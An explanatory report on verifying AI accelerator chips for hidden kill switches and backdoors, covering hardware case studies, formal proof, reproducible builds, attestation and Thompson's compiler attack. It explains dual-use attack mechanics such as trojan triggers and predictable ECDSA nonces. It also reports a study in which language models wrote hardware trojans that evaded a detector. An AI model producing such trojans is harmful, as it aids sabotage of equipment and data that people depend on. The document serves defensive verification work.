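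According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, Domas knew of the function only in C3 chips of the Nehemiah type made in 2003, although VIA had stated in the datasheet that all C3 processors contained it. Fifteen years later, the person who had studied the function most closely in public apparently still didn't know how widespread it was. A rule that only required makers to declare every function would not prevent this. An operator would need a declaration that its engineers could find and check, including the factory setting of each switch on the chips it received.

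### Unused registers in Apple's chips

In 2023, researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky analyzed an attack on the iPhones of the company's own staff and named it Operation Triangulation. The attack began with an invisible iMessage attachment, used four previously unknown vulnerabilities and installed spyware on the phone. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) could explain most of it, but one step depended on hardware they could not identify.

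Hardware in recent iPhones prevents changes to the most sensitive parts of memory, even by an attacker who can write to the rest of the operating system's memory. The attackers got past this protection by sending data, a destination address and a short check code to a set of hardware registers. The chip then wrote the data directly to the protected memory.

Larin and colleagues found no mention of these registers in Apple's device descriptions, published source code or firmware. The neighbouring addresses served the graphics coprocessor, so they guessed that the registers probably belonged to it too. The coprocessor crashed when they tried to access the registers, which supported the guess. Apple's M1 chip for Macs also had the feature, and a trace of the relevant addresses showed that macOS never used them.

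The attack worked on five generations of phone chip, from the A12 to the A16. Apple began selling phones with the A12 in 2018, so phones with the feature had been on sale for about five years. Apple responded with a software update that blocked access to the registers.

The Kaspersky team first guessed that the feature was for debugging or factory testing, or that Apple had included it by mistake. In January 2024 they added that the hardware hacker Hector Martin had recognised the check code as an error-correcting code, which suggested that the feature was a tool for debugging the chip's cache, its small store of fast memory. They still didn't know whether Apple had designed the tool or bought it from a supplier, or how the attackers had learned to use it. The attackers might have worked it out by experiment, but they would have had to discover what every register did and the order in which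 to use them. A leaked document or help from an insider would explain it more easily. The feature would be a backdoor only if Apple had deliberately helped the attackers, and the team found no evidence that it had.

Reading firmware may not reveal hidden capabilities. In this case, Apple's firmware did not use the registers, so even a perfect audit of its source code could have missed them. The researchers found them because someone had already used them against professional security investigators. Researchers could not discover a hidden kill switch this way until someone triggered it, by which time the chips would have stopped working.

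### The ESP32 commands

The ESP32, a wireless microcontroller that the Chinese company Espressif has sold since 2016, is used in millions of household devices. On 6 March 2025, the Spanish security company Tarlogic presented 29 undocumented commands that its researchers had found in the chip. *Tarlogic discovers undocumented HCI commands in Espressif's ESP32 module* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that the commands can read and write the chip's memory and send some low-level radio packets that the chip would not normally allow.

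Tarlogic's press release called this a backdoor, but the researchers' slides did not, as Elektroda pointed out. Other Bluetooth chipmakers have similar commands. Within days Tarlogic changed its description to "hidden feature", although All3DP's *Espressif Denies ESP32 Backdoor, Will Remove ‘Debug Commands’ Anyway* reported that the company still thought the commands could help attackers conceal backdoors or tamper with the supply chain. Espressif (2025) complained on 10 March that some news outlets had not corrected their stories.

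*ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands* (Jain, 2025) sets out Espressif's technical defence. In most products the application and the Bluetooth controller run on the same processor, so any program able to send the commands already has full access to the memory. Nobody can send them by radio or over the internet without first exploiting another flaw. In a less common arrangement, the ESP32 acts as a radio for a separate computer, and an attacker who controlled that computer could use the commands to access the ESP32 too. Outside experts broadly agreed. INCIBE judged that the commands posed no risk by themselves but reflected bad practice. By the end of May, Espressif had released a fix that removed access to them and had promised to document all its commands of this type.

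Jain's defence works because the company that builds a product around an ESP32 chooses the application that runs on it. The owner of an H100 has much less control because the chip rejects firmware that lacks an approved signature. If an accelerator had a debug command that only signed firmware could use, the maker could still use it even though ordinary attackers could not. The need for privileged access would therefore not reassure an operator that suspects the maker.

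### The Supermicro report

In the ProASIC3, C3, iPhone and ESP32 cases, anyone could buy the chip and try to repeat the finding. This was not possible with the best-known allegation of hidden hardware. On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny spy chips on server motherboards made by Supermicro, an American company whose customers included Apple and Amazon. According to *Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware* (2018), the story relied on 17 anonymous sources and alleged that the operation targeted 30 US companies. In AIwire's (2018) summary of Bloomberg's account, Amazon was considering buying a start-up in 2015 and discovered the doctored servers after having a firm in Ontario examine the start-up's security.

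Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the central claims of Bloomberg's story, and Supermicro's share price fell 40% (Sverdlik, 2018, *AWS, Apple, Supermicro Attack Bloomberg’s Spy Chip Report*). In December 2018, Supermicro said that an audit had found no malicious components (Fleishman, 2018, *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*). Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up in 2021, but AppleInsider found nothing in it to corroborate the original story (*SuperMicro server spy chip story returns, with no more proof than before*, 2021).

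Nobody has publicly produced one of the alleged chips, which is stronger evidence against Bloomberg's story than the companies' denials. A customer can look for an extra component on a circuit board with a magnifier and a photograph of a normal board. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, thought the attack plausible but did not believe it had happened, because a photograph would have appeared by then if large numbers of motherboards had malicious chips. He also thought that spies had easier and less obvious ways to get into such equipment.

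Schneier's argument about the photograph is much weaker when the accusation concerns a circuit inside a chip, as in China's complaint about the H20. A few thousand extra transistors would not show up in a photograph of the board. If no buyer had found such a circuit after several years, that would be only weak evidence that it didn't exist.

### What four discoveries say about the rest

The four cases prove that undeclared or little-known functions can stay in chips for years after sale. They are much less useful for estimating how many such functions exist. Four discoveries would suggest a total of about eight if each hidden function had a 50% chance of being discovered, but about 400 if the chance were 1%. Nobody knows the true chance, partly because researchers who search a chip and find nothing seldom publish.

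The chance of finding an undeclared function also depends on how well it is hidden. Actel's own software contained traces of the ProASIC3 access, and VIA had described its alternate instructions in a datasheet. The ESP32 commands used the chip's normal Bluetooth interface, and Kaspersky had a working attack to study. None of these functions was hidden as well as the trojan that waits for two particular 64-bit values in a row. The lack of a proven malicious backdoor therefore doesn't show that such backdoors are rare, because malicious ones are presumably the hardest to find.

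Discovery also depended on a few skilled people who happened to pick the right chip. Two researchers found the ProASIC3 access, and one man working independently found the C3's hidden mode. No buyer's acceptance test or regulator's inspection uncovered any of the four functions. Nvidia's accelerators are valuable enough to attract skilled researchers, but they cost far more than an ESP32, and their signed firmware gives outsiders fewer ways to gain access.

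### Function and intent

Researchers can demonstrate a function by making the chip perform it, and others can repeat the experiment. This doesn't show whether someone put the function there deliberately, so evidence of intent usually has to come from documents or witnesses. For example, leaked documents tied the random-number standard Dual_EC_DRBG to the US National Security Agency.

Undeclared functions often have a plausible innocent explanation. Espressif and Microsemi both said that theirs were for testing or debugging, and VIA had listed testing and debugging among the purposes of its alternate instructions before anyone accused it of wrongdoing. A test function would therefore be a good disguise for a deliberate backdoor.

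Suppose the operator of the 10,000 accelerators again starts with a 5% suspicion of a backdoor, then finds a working test port that the maker never mentioned. If one honest maker in 20 leaves such a port open by mistake, and half of dishonest makers would disguise a backdoor as a forgotten test port, the operator's estimate should rise to about 34%. That large an increase might be enough to stop the purchase, but an honest mistake would still be the more likely explanation.

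Before buying, the operator can ask the maker for a complete list of test and debug functions that states how to reach each one, whether the factory has disabled it and who holds any key. If an engineer later found a working function missing from the list, the maker would have broken the agreement whether it had lied or forgotten. The contract could then provide for a refund or an independent inspection without anyone having to prove a motive. The maker would also have a reason to search its own chip thoroughly, which it can do far more easily than an outsider because it has the design files.

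## Published designs and formal proof

The people who found undeclared functions in the ProASIC3, the C3, Apple's phone chips and the ESP32 all worked without the makers' design files. Makers could spare buyers that work by publishing the files, but few do. Since 2019, several large companies have published designs for one security-critical block, the root of trust, and one of those designs now ships in laptops.

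### What a reader can check in each file

Suppose the maker of the 10,000 accelerators publishes everything about its location responder. The specification would state that the responder takes in a random number, signs it and returns the signature. The operator can use the specification to judge whether the declared function is acceptable, for instance whether the reply includes a serial number that the operator would rather keep private. The operator can't use it to learn about a function that the designer left out.

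The RTL is far more useful because it defines every register in the block and how each one changes. Engineers can read it, simulate it and try to prove properties of it. Any trigger the designer put in the RTL is in those files, though perhaps in a form that no one would recognise.

Hardly anyone can read a netlist with a million gates, but software can prove that it behaves exactly as the RTL does, and chipmakers run such equivalence checks routinely. The operator needs the netlist mainly to catch what engineers add after they finish the RTL. A common addition is a scan chain, which links the chip's registers so that factory testers can shift out their contents one bit at a time. The chain includes the register that holds the private key unless the designers exclude it.

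Other software can extract the gates and wires from a layout and compare them with the netlist. A laboratory also needs the layout to compare images of the silicon with the design. Even a chip maker that wants to publish the layout may be unable to, because the foundry usually supplies the shapes of the individual gates under a confidentiality agreement.

Makers can also publish their tests and a coverage report, which shows how much of the design the tests exercised. For the OpenTitan security chip, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports coverage above 90% and more than 40,000 tests a night. High coverage is good evidence against ordinary bugs but poor evidence against a trojan, because a line of code counts as covered once it has run. For example, a line could set a status bit to its normal value unless the last number received was M, a secret constant. Every test would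 run that line, but almost certainly none would send M and trigger the trojan.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is a design for a small, separate security chip that checks a machine's firmware at start-up, stores keys and performs cryptography. Google and its partners spent seven years on it, and the non-profit company lowRISC maintains it. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker, began producing the first version in 2025, and by March 2026 it was shipping in Chromebooks.

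Anyone can download OpenTitan's RTL, firmware, tests and documentation. The layout and analogue circuitry are closed. The analogue circuitry includes the noise source that supplies random numbers, and the public files contain only a simulation model of it. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes laboratory attacks on early and production chips, which led to several improvements. The German institute worked with the design teams and tested how well the chip resists attackers, not whether the designers hid something in it.

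Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into a larger chip, such as a processor, a GPU or a storage controller. It gives the chip an identity, measures the firmware the chip loads and signs the measurements. According to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia set up the project in 2022. The same four companies form its technical committee, which decides major questions by a three-quarters vote (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025). So if Nvidia is the suspect, it has one of the four votes on the design but can't pass a change alone.

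The Caliptra project publishes its RTL, firmware, test benches and coverage reports, and outside firms carry out formal verification. Each chipmaker adds its own memory, fuses and noise source around the published core. If someone could predict the noise source's output, they might also be able to predict the keys made from it, and nobody could tell by reading the Caliptra code.

Caliptra is also tiny compared with the chip it protects. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) gives its size as 1,640,145 logic gates and 585 kB of working memory. At four transistors per gate and six per bit of memory, that is about 35 million transistors, or 0.04% of the number in an H100. Checking every gate in Caliptra would therefore provide no information about the other 99.96% of a chip that size.

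It is hard to find out which data-centre chips contain either design. In 2022, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they bought. Bryankel reported "broad adoption" three years later but named no chips. Google (2024) wrote that Caliptra supports trust in the firmware of its CPUs, GPUs and TPUs (Google's own AI accelerators), but it did not name specific models either.

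AMD (2026) lists secure boot and encrypted links among the features of its newest accelerators, the MI400 series, and NVIDIA advertises hardware attestation for its own, Vera Rubin. Neither announcement mentions Caliptra, so it remains unclear whether these chips use it. Microsoft says it put a security chip called the Azure Integrated HSM into every new Azure server in 2025, but that is a separate in-house product. Google said in March 2026 that it was preparing OpenTitan for its data centres and expected to deploy it there later in the year. According to OpenTitan's timeline, Rivos, a start-up designing data-centre chips, announced progress in October 2025 on a root of trust derived from OpenTitan.

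### Nvidia's closed control processor

An Nvidia GPU has many small processors that manage the rest of the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) relays reports of 10 to 40 of these processors per GPU, all based on RISC-V. RISC-V is an open standard that lists the instructions a processor must execute, but anyone may design a processor for it and keep the design secret, as Nvidia does.

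Some of these cores form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver on the host computer. According to an account that Petrie and Aarne quote, it "has full access to everything in the GPU", including the memory controllers. This would be the obvious place for a designer to put a kill switch or an exfiltration path. Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel driver in 2022, but on recent GPUs the system processor does much of the work that the driver used to do, and Nvidia supplies the processor's firmware as a signed binary.

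Petrie and Aarne add that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on these cores. Nvidia may therefore have strong proofs about its own chips, but a buyer who cannot see the design or the statements Nvidia proved has to take those proofs on trust, along with the company's denial of backdoors.

### Proving one small property

Formal verification uses software to prove that a design has a stated property for every possible input. For example, a simple responder might have a private key d, a unit that computes signatures, and two outputs: the signature and a one-bit "busy" flag. The operator wants to know that no output depends on the key except through the signature unit.

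The software makes two copies of the circuit and starts them with identical values in every register except the one that holds the key, which is d in one copy and d′ in the other. Both copies receive the same inputs. The software then cuts the wires that leave each signature unit and feeds the same arbitrary values, σ, into both copies at the cut, which removes the permitted route. If the outputs can still differ, the key must be reaching them some other way. Written out, the property is:

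out(d, x, σ, t) = out(d′, x, σ, t) for all keys d and d′, all input sequences x, all values of σ and all times t.

Now suppose the designer has written the flag as

busy = running XOR (nonce = M AND d₀),

where M is a secret 128-bit constant and d₀ is the first bit of the key. The flag behaves normally until someone sends M, and then reveals one bit of the key. A random test has one chance in 2^128 of sending M. The software doesn't guess. It works out that the two flags differ exactly when the nonce is M and the first bits of d and d′ are different, finds that both conditions can hold together, and prints M as its counterexample.

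If the design is clean, the software has to show by induction that no difference can appear, however long the chip runs. All registers except the key start identical in the two copies. If they are identical in one clock cycle, and the rules for the next cycle and for the outputs use only those registers, the shared inputs and σ, then the outputs match and the registers are identical in the next cycle. The same reasoning applies to each later cycle, so the outputs always match.

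A design with a trigger that waits for two particular 64-bit values in a row fails the second step immediately, though testers would need 10^18 years to find the trigger. The software checks the case where the first value has already arrived, and in that case the second value exposes the key. Sometimes the software raises a false alarm because it starts from register values that the chip can never reach, and engineers have to prove an additional fact to rule those values out.

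### What the proof leaves out

The proof exempts the signature unit, so a designer could put the leak there. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, the unit picks a fresh secret number u for each signature and computes

s = (h + r·d)/u mod n,

where h is a hash of the message, r is a number derived from u, and n is a public constant. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who knows u can rearrange the equation to get d = (s·u − h)/r mod n. A malicious unit could choose values of u that look random but that its designer can predict. Every signature would be valid, and any one of them would give the designer the whole key. To exclude this, the operator needs a second proof, that the unit correctly computes a scheme such as Ed25519, in which the key and the message completely determine the signature.

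Neither proof rules out a kill switch. The operator could add a third property, that every valid request gets a reply within 10,000 clock cycles, but only if somebody thought of it. For a very small block, engineers can write a complete specification that fixes every output in every cycle, then prove that the RTL matches it. This rules out any undeclared digital function, but the specification may be as long and as hard to check as the RTL.

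A proof also applies only to the model that the software examined. The model above has only digital outputs at each clock tick, so it can't reveal a circuit that leaks the key through small changes in power use. Verification engineers often set the software to assume that test mode is off, which would have excluded an access route like the ProASIC3's. If a contractor later adds a scan chain that includes the key register, the proof about the RTL is still correct, but a tester can read the key from the chip. Repeating the proof on the final netlist, without assuming that test mode is off, would catch the scan chain but not anything that the foundry changed.

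In practice, circuit size limits formal proof. Nobody can run the two-copy check on all 80 billion transistors of an H100, because each additional one-bit register doubles the number of states a circuit can be in. Engineers therefore generally prove properties of separate blocks and then argue less formally about how the blocks fit together.

### Searching RTL for trojans

A detector that recognised trojans by their appearance would spare engineers from writing down every property. Researchers usually test such detectors on Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with inserted trojans. Earlier systems turned the circuit into a graph and trained a neural network to spot suspicious parts. More recent ones give the code to a language model.

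In *TrojanWhisper*, posted in December 2024, Faruque and colleagues gave three general-purpose language models the RTL of a memory, an encryption unit and a serial port, with and without trojans. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found every trojan and raised no false alarms. But the models might have seen public benchmarks during training, and some Trust-Hub files have "Trojan" in a module's name, so the researchers renamed the variables and rearranged the code. Gemini still made no mistakes, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each missed about one trojan in seven, and a third of Llama's alarms were false.

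The circuits were small, and a miss rate of one in seven suggests there were few test cases. Newer models would probably do better, but language models can also help the attacker. In a companion paper, *Unleashing GHOST*, the same group had language models write trojans. Almost nine in ten of GPT-4's attempts worked, and a machine-learning detector caught none of the models' working trojans.

False alarms matter more on a large design. Suppose an accelerator's RTL has 10,000 modules, one of which contains a trojan, and a detector catches 95% of trojans but wrongly flags 2% of clean modules. It will raise about 200 false alarms, which would take one engineer most of a year to check at one day each. The engineer's pay for that time is small compared with the price of a $300 million order. The 95% figure is less reliable than the 2%, because a designer who plans to publish the RTL can run the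 same detector first and rewrite the trojan until it passes. A detector's score on Trust-Hub is therefore little evidence that it would catch such a trojan.

### Whether an open design rules out a hidden capability

Expert review of an open chip design can miss a malicious function in the RTL, even if the reviewers are excellent and have plenty of time. A search that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence than a proof, but it is much stronger evidence for an open design than for a closed chip, because every reader has the complete code and can build on what others have checked. Advocates of open hardware often argue that publication solves the verification problem. The think tank IFP, for example, overstates what review can show when it writes that an open design should let independent experts "confirm the absence of hidden vulnerabilities or backdoors".

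The argument also assumes that the published specification is sound. The standard counterexample is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006. Its specification included two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it outputs the x-coordinate of the point s·Q, without its top 16 bits, and replaces s with the x-coordinate of s·P.

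In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that anyone who knew a number e for which P = e·Q could use one of the generator's outputs to predict all the later ones, and so any keys that a device made from them. That person could recover the point s·Q by trying the 65,536 possibilities for the output's missing bits. Multiplying that point by e gives e·s·Q = s·P, whose x-coordinate is the generator's next secret number.

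Whoever chose P and Q could easily have picked e first, but working out e from the published points is infeasible, so Shumow and Ferguson couldn't show that anyone knew it. In 2013, press reports based on leaked documents said that the National Security Agency had written a backdoor into the standard. NIST advised people to stop using it and later withdrew it. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall code, and outside researchers found that the intruder had replaced Q.

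A chip that implemented Dual_EC_DRBG perfectly would pass an equivalence check against the standard, and a trojan detector would find no trigger because there isn't one. The only visible warning was that nobody had explained where the constants P and Q came from. Readers of a published design should therefore ask for the reason behind each constant. Petrie and colleagues similarly suggest that, under a treaty, experts from both sides would review every design decision and investigate any that the designer couldn't justify.

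The chip that the operator receives must also match the published design. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against the RTL as an unsolved research problem. Without such a check, the operator can't confirm that the maker built the chip from the published design.

The decoy objection applies even if a chip's copy of Caliptra matches the published design perfectly. An accelerator could contain that copy beside a closed control processor with its own signing key, and the closed processor could answer attestation requests while Caliptra sat idle. The operator could switch Caliptra off to see whether the signed replies stop, but the closed processor could detect the change and stop replying too. To rule out a decoy, the operator needs the design of every component that can send a reply or use a key, which is much more than the design of Caliptra.

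A designer may not need a decoy. If the control processor's firmware contained a backdoor, a working Caliptra would sign a correct hash of that firmware, just as Nvidia's attestation service would pass it.

Publishing a design gives a buyer good evidence about a small block if the specification is complete, the constants are explained and someone has checked the silicon. The buyer still learns almost nothing about a neighbouring unpublished block that can read the same memory.

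### An open guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne propose putting a rule-checking processor, which they call a guarantee processor, beside each AI chip. Its design is published, and it sits in an enclosure that resists tampering or reveals it. In the strongest version, which they call the interlock, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The guarantee processor could not then be an idle decoy, because the accelerator would have no other connection to the network. An exfiltration path inside the accelerator would have to get its data past the guarantee processor, but it could still disguise the data as normal traffic, and a kill switch inside the accelerator would still work.

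Publishing this processor's design is only one of the safeguards they suggest. Laboratories could also compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Alternatively, the logic could run on an FPGA, whose regular structure may be easier to inspect and whose configuration the public can audit. The ProASIC3 was an FPGA, however, so this option shifts some of the trust to the FPGA's maker. A third suggestion is to buy processors from several manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the majority result. The other processors would outvote one with a backdoor, although Petrie and Aarne warn that each extra processor may give a saboteur another way to stop the chip.

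Estimates of the time needed differ widely. IFP thinks that three years and about $30 million would be enough to develop the technology to the point where industry could take over. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chipmakers instead build the processor into new accelerators, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the older ones in frontier AI work.

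Chipmakers usually object that publishing their designs would give away trade secrets. This is a serious objection for the circuits that do an accelerator's arithmetic, because a rival could learn from the RTL how the maker gets its speed, and the maker may have no right to publish blocks that it licensed from other companies. The objection is much weaker for a root of trust, which mostly performs standard cryptography. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, though competitors, have already published one together, called Caliptra.

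Petrie and Aarne argue that a guarantee processor is also suited to a published design and formal proof, because it can be small and simple and needn't be fast. That is plausible for a processor that answers location challenges or checks licences, but less convincing for the more ambitious uses they propose. They want it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip. A processor that powerful would be neither small nor simple, and might need the kind of circuits that makers most want to protect.

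The hardest case is a component like Nvidia's GPU System Processor, which has enough access to worry a suspicious buyer and may also contain trade secrets about how the chip manages its work. Petrie and colleagues favor encouraging companies to publish such modules. A maker that refused could let a few outsiders read the design in confidence, but other buyers would then have to trust those outsiders.

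## Firmware: source code, reproducible builds and signed updates

The maker of an AI chip can replace the firmware on its control processors long after the sale, so firmware is the most likely place for a hidden capability. The maker can wait until a dispute begins, send a malicious version to one customer and erase it with the next update. This requires no accomplice at the foundry, because the chips accept any firmware the maker has signed. To put a kill switch in the silicon instead, the maker would have to design it before production starts, include it in every chip and leave the evidence there permanently.

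An administrator who upgrades an H100's driver to fix a bug may replace the GPU's firmware without noticing. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) uses Nvidia's patents and observations of its driver to work out how an H100 starts. The main firmware for the GPU System Processor typically comes in the same package as the driver. At start-up, the driver copies the firmware into the server's memory, and a small security processor on the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on the first part. That part then checks and loads the rest.

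### How a reproducible build works

Suppose the maker publishes the source code for version 1 of its firmware, and the operator's engineers find nothing wrong with it. The chips run a compiled binary image, which the maker could have built from different source code. A reproducible build lets outsiders check whether the binary matches the published code. The Reproducible Builds project, which members of the Debian Linux community launched in 2015, has been central to developing the method, according to *Lila* (2026), a paper on monitoring such builds.

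The maker first publishes every source file, including the build scripts, with a hash that identifies this exact version. It also has to specify the exact version of the compiler and of each library, because a newer compiler may translate the same program into different machine code.

Two builds from the same source and tools often differ. A compiler may record the build time or the build folder's name, process files in whatever order the disk lists them, or generate random identifiers. If the image contains the build time, a build one second later will have a different hash. Developers remove this variation with tools such as SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives every build the same agreed date. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) lists it among the standard remedies.

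Independent builders then compile the source on their own machines and compare hashes of the resulting firmware images. At least one builder should be beyond the maker's influence, such as a laboratory in the operator's country. If the hashes differ, the program diffoscope can show where the images differ.

The builders can't reproduce the maker's signature, because only the maker has the private key, but they can copy it from the official image and test it against their own build. The signature will be valid only if the signed contents are identical. If a harmless difference remains, the builders can document it. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) calls this an accountable build.

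The last step is to check that the chip loaded this image. The operator can hash the firmware file in the driver package, but this shows only what the server received. To learn what the chip loaded, the operator needs the hash the chip reports through attestation. The maker must also specify which bytes the chip hashes, so the builders can calculate the same value.

### How often builds match

In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) studied 115 deployments of software for trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor that can attest to the code inside them. Reproducible builds ought to be common for this software, since it is meant to let users check what is running, but only 27 of the 115 deployments came with both source code and a reference to compare it with. The researchers reproduced ten (about 9% of the total), seven from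 public instructions and three with the developers' help.

Most of the causes the researchers identified were mundane. One Microsoft build failed to match until the developers revealed the name of the folder they had used. The instructions for another project, Gramine, named one version of Linux, but its developers had built the release on a different one. Two server programs could never match because each build generated a new certificate. The cause remained unknown for 11 of the 17 projects that the researchers could not reproduce.

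A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, and it gives a dishonest maker a good excuse. British inspectors of Huawei's equipment faced the same difficulty. But a chipmaker controls its own build system and could fix most of these problems if customers insisted. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools designed for reproducibility succeeded, compared with about 5% of those that specified no build system. Ten of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed said reproducibility wasn't a priority.

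Someone also has to rebuild the firmware and check that the result matches the published version. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible builds bring users no benefit without independent verifiers and software that acts on their results. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) describes a verifier that F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android software, has run since 2018. It rebuilds apps after publication and posts the results, but skips some that need too much computing power. An operator spending $300 million on chips could easily afford a similar service for a few firmware images.

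### Thompson's compiler attack

A match proves that the image came from the published source and the named tools. The source may still contain a backdoor that nobody recognised, as the Dual_EC_DRBG standard did. The compiler could also be malicious. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) warns that builders using the same compromised compiler can all produce the same malicious image.

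In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why reading a compiler's source might not reveal a backdoor. He described a compiler that added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this, so he described a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. After building this version once, an attacker could delete both changes from the source, and every compiler built from the clean source with the infected binary would still inherit the attack. An attacker could use the same trick to make a firmware compiler add a kill switch whenever it compiled the licence check.

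Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered this attack by bringing in another compiler. Call the suspect compiler's binary A and its published source s, and let T be a compiler from an unrelated developer. Write T(s) for the binary that T produces from s. The builders proceed as follows:

1. They compile s with T to get B = T(s). B's bytes differ from A's, because T generates different machine code, but B should do exactly what s describes.
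2. They compile s again, this time with B, to get C = B(s).
3. They compare C with A, which the maker says it built by compiling s with A itself.

If A is a faithful translation of s, then A and B are two translations of the same program. They must produce the same output when given s as input, so C and A are identical. If A contains Thompson's attack, it has code that isn't in s. Unless T contains a matching attack, C won't have that code and will differ from A.

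Wheeler proved the method formally and tried it on four compilers. These included GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted. The method needs compilers that give the same output every time. T can have bugs or even backdoors, as long as it translates s faithfully. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the builders can keep their choice of T secret.

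Diverse double-compiling shows only that a compiler matches its source code, so someone still has to read the source. It also can't be used if the chipmaker's compiler is closed-source. Nvidia's control processors follow the RISC-V standard, which GCC and other open compilers support, so Nvidia should need a closed compiler less than a company with its own private instruction set would.

### What a rebuild can't reach

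Some makers encrypt their firmware so that rivals can't copy it and attackers can't search it for bugs. The chip decrypts the image with an internal key. Independent builders can compile the source, but they can't compare their result with an encrypted image. The maker could give them the decryption key. Alternatively, the chip could report a hash of the decrypted image, but the operator would have to trust the chip to report it correctly. If the maker has published the source, encryption protects little, and the operator should ask why the image is still encrypted.

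The first instructions that run when a chip starts come from boot code fixed in the silicon. No update can change this code, so the maker can't add a backdoor to it later, but it also can't repair a flaw. Baker and colleagues cite Apple's boot code, in which researchers found vulnerabilities that Apple could not patch. A maker could publish the source of its boot code, but the operator couldn't trust a program to read out the copy in its chips, because the program would run on the same suspect hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest delayering chips and scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part with the first-stage loader.

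Attestation has a related weakness because it relies on firmware to report on itself. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 derives the key that signs its reports from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. Different firmware produces a different key, so firmware substituted by a thief can't easily pass for the original. But this works only if the start-up code measures the firmware correctly, and the chip's maker wrote that code. Malicious start-up code could hash a clean image and then run a different one. Baker and colleagues compare this to Thompson's attack, though they still expect attestation to catch less sophisticated firmware trojans.

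### Secure boot and attestation from the buyer's side

Secure boot protects the operator from a thief or technician who tries to install altered firmware, but it also stops the operator from installing its own. Even if the operator has the source for version 1 and removes a function it dislikes, the chip won't run the result without the maker's signature, though it will run anything the maker signs.

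Attestation shows the operator which of the maker's images is running. An H100's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions, which the operator's verification software uses to download lists of permitted values from Nvidia. The software then compares those values with the report. As with Fleet Intelligence's daily check, a pass shows that Nvidia approved the firmware, not that it is harmless. Nvidia says it generates these lists as part of its firmware builds, so a build with a backdoor would come with a list that matched it.

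The operator could run the verification software on its own servers, but Nvidia would still supply the chip's identity key, the certificates and the permitted values. Attestation is much better evidence if the operator has rebuilt version 1 itself, because it can then replace Nvidia's permitted value with its own hash. A match means that the chip reports running the code that the operator's engineers read.

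Even then, attestation provides little evidence about kill switches. Gu and colleagues note that the H100's confidential-computing features protect the secrecy and integrity of data but do not guarantee that the chip will stay available. These features can also give the maker a new way to interrupt work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. If the operator's software checked certificates with Nvidia online, Nvidia could block new confidential sessions by revoking a certificate, without changing any firmware.

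A daily check also misses any firmware that runs only between checks. Baker and colleagues propose challenging chips at random times, or building in a counter that rises whenever a chip runs without properly signed firmware. Either would make it harder for a cheating operator to swap the firmware between checks. A cheating chipmaker is harder to catch, because it designs the counter and can sign the replacement firmware.

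### Version 1 is clean and version 2 disables the chip

In March the operator's engineers read all of version 1. Three laboratories reproduce the image, and all 10,000 accelerators attest to the same hash. In November the maker releases version 2, which repairs a serious security flaw but also contains a few new lines that stop the chip on 1 January if its serial number belongs to the operator's order.

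Every safeguard works as designed. Secure boot finds a valid signature and accepts version 2. The chips report its correct hash, and the maker's verification service returns a pass because version 2 is on its list of approved firmware. A month-long trial on ten chips in November reveals no problem, but on 1 January all 10,000 chips stop working.

The operator tries to reinstall version 1, the only clean version, but the chips reject it because they have already accepted a newer one. Many devices block old firmware this way so that attackers can't bring back a version with a known flaw. *FAARM* (2025), a design for securing the firmware of Arm's Mali GPUs, uses a simple form of this rule, which requires each new version number to be higher than the last one accepted.

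The audit in March was correct, but it covered code the chips no longer ran. To stay protected, the operator needs someone to check each version before the chips accept it. If the maker publishes the source and the build is reproducible, engineers can focus on the lines that changed since version 1, which is far less work than another full audit.

### Remedies and their costs

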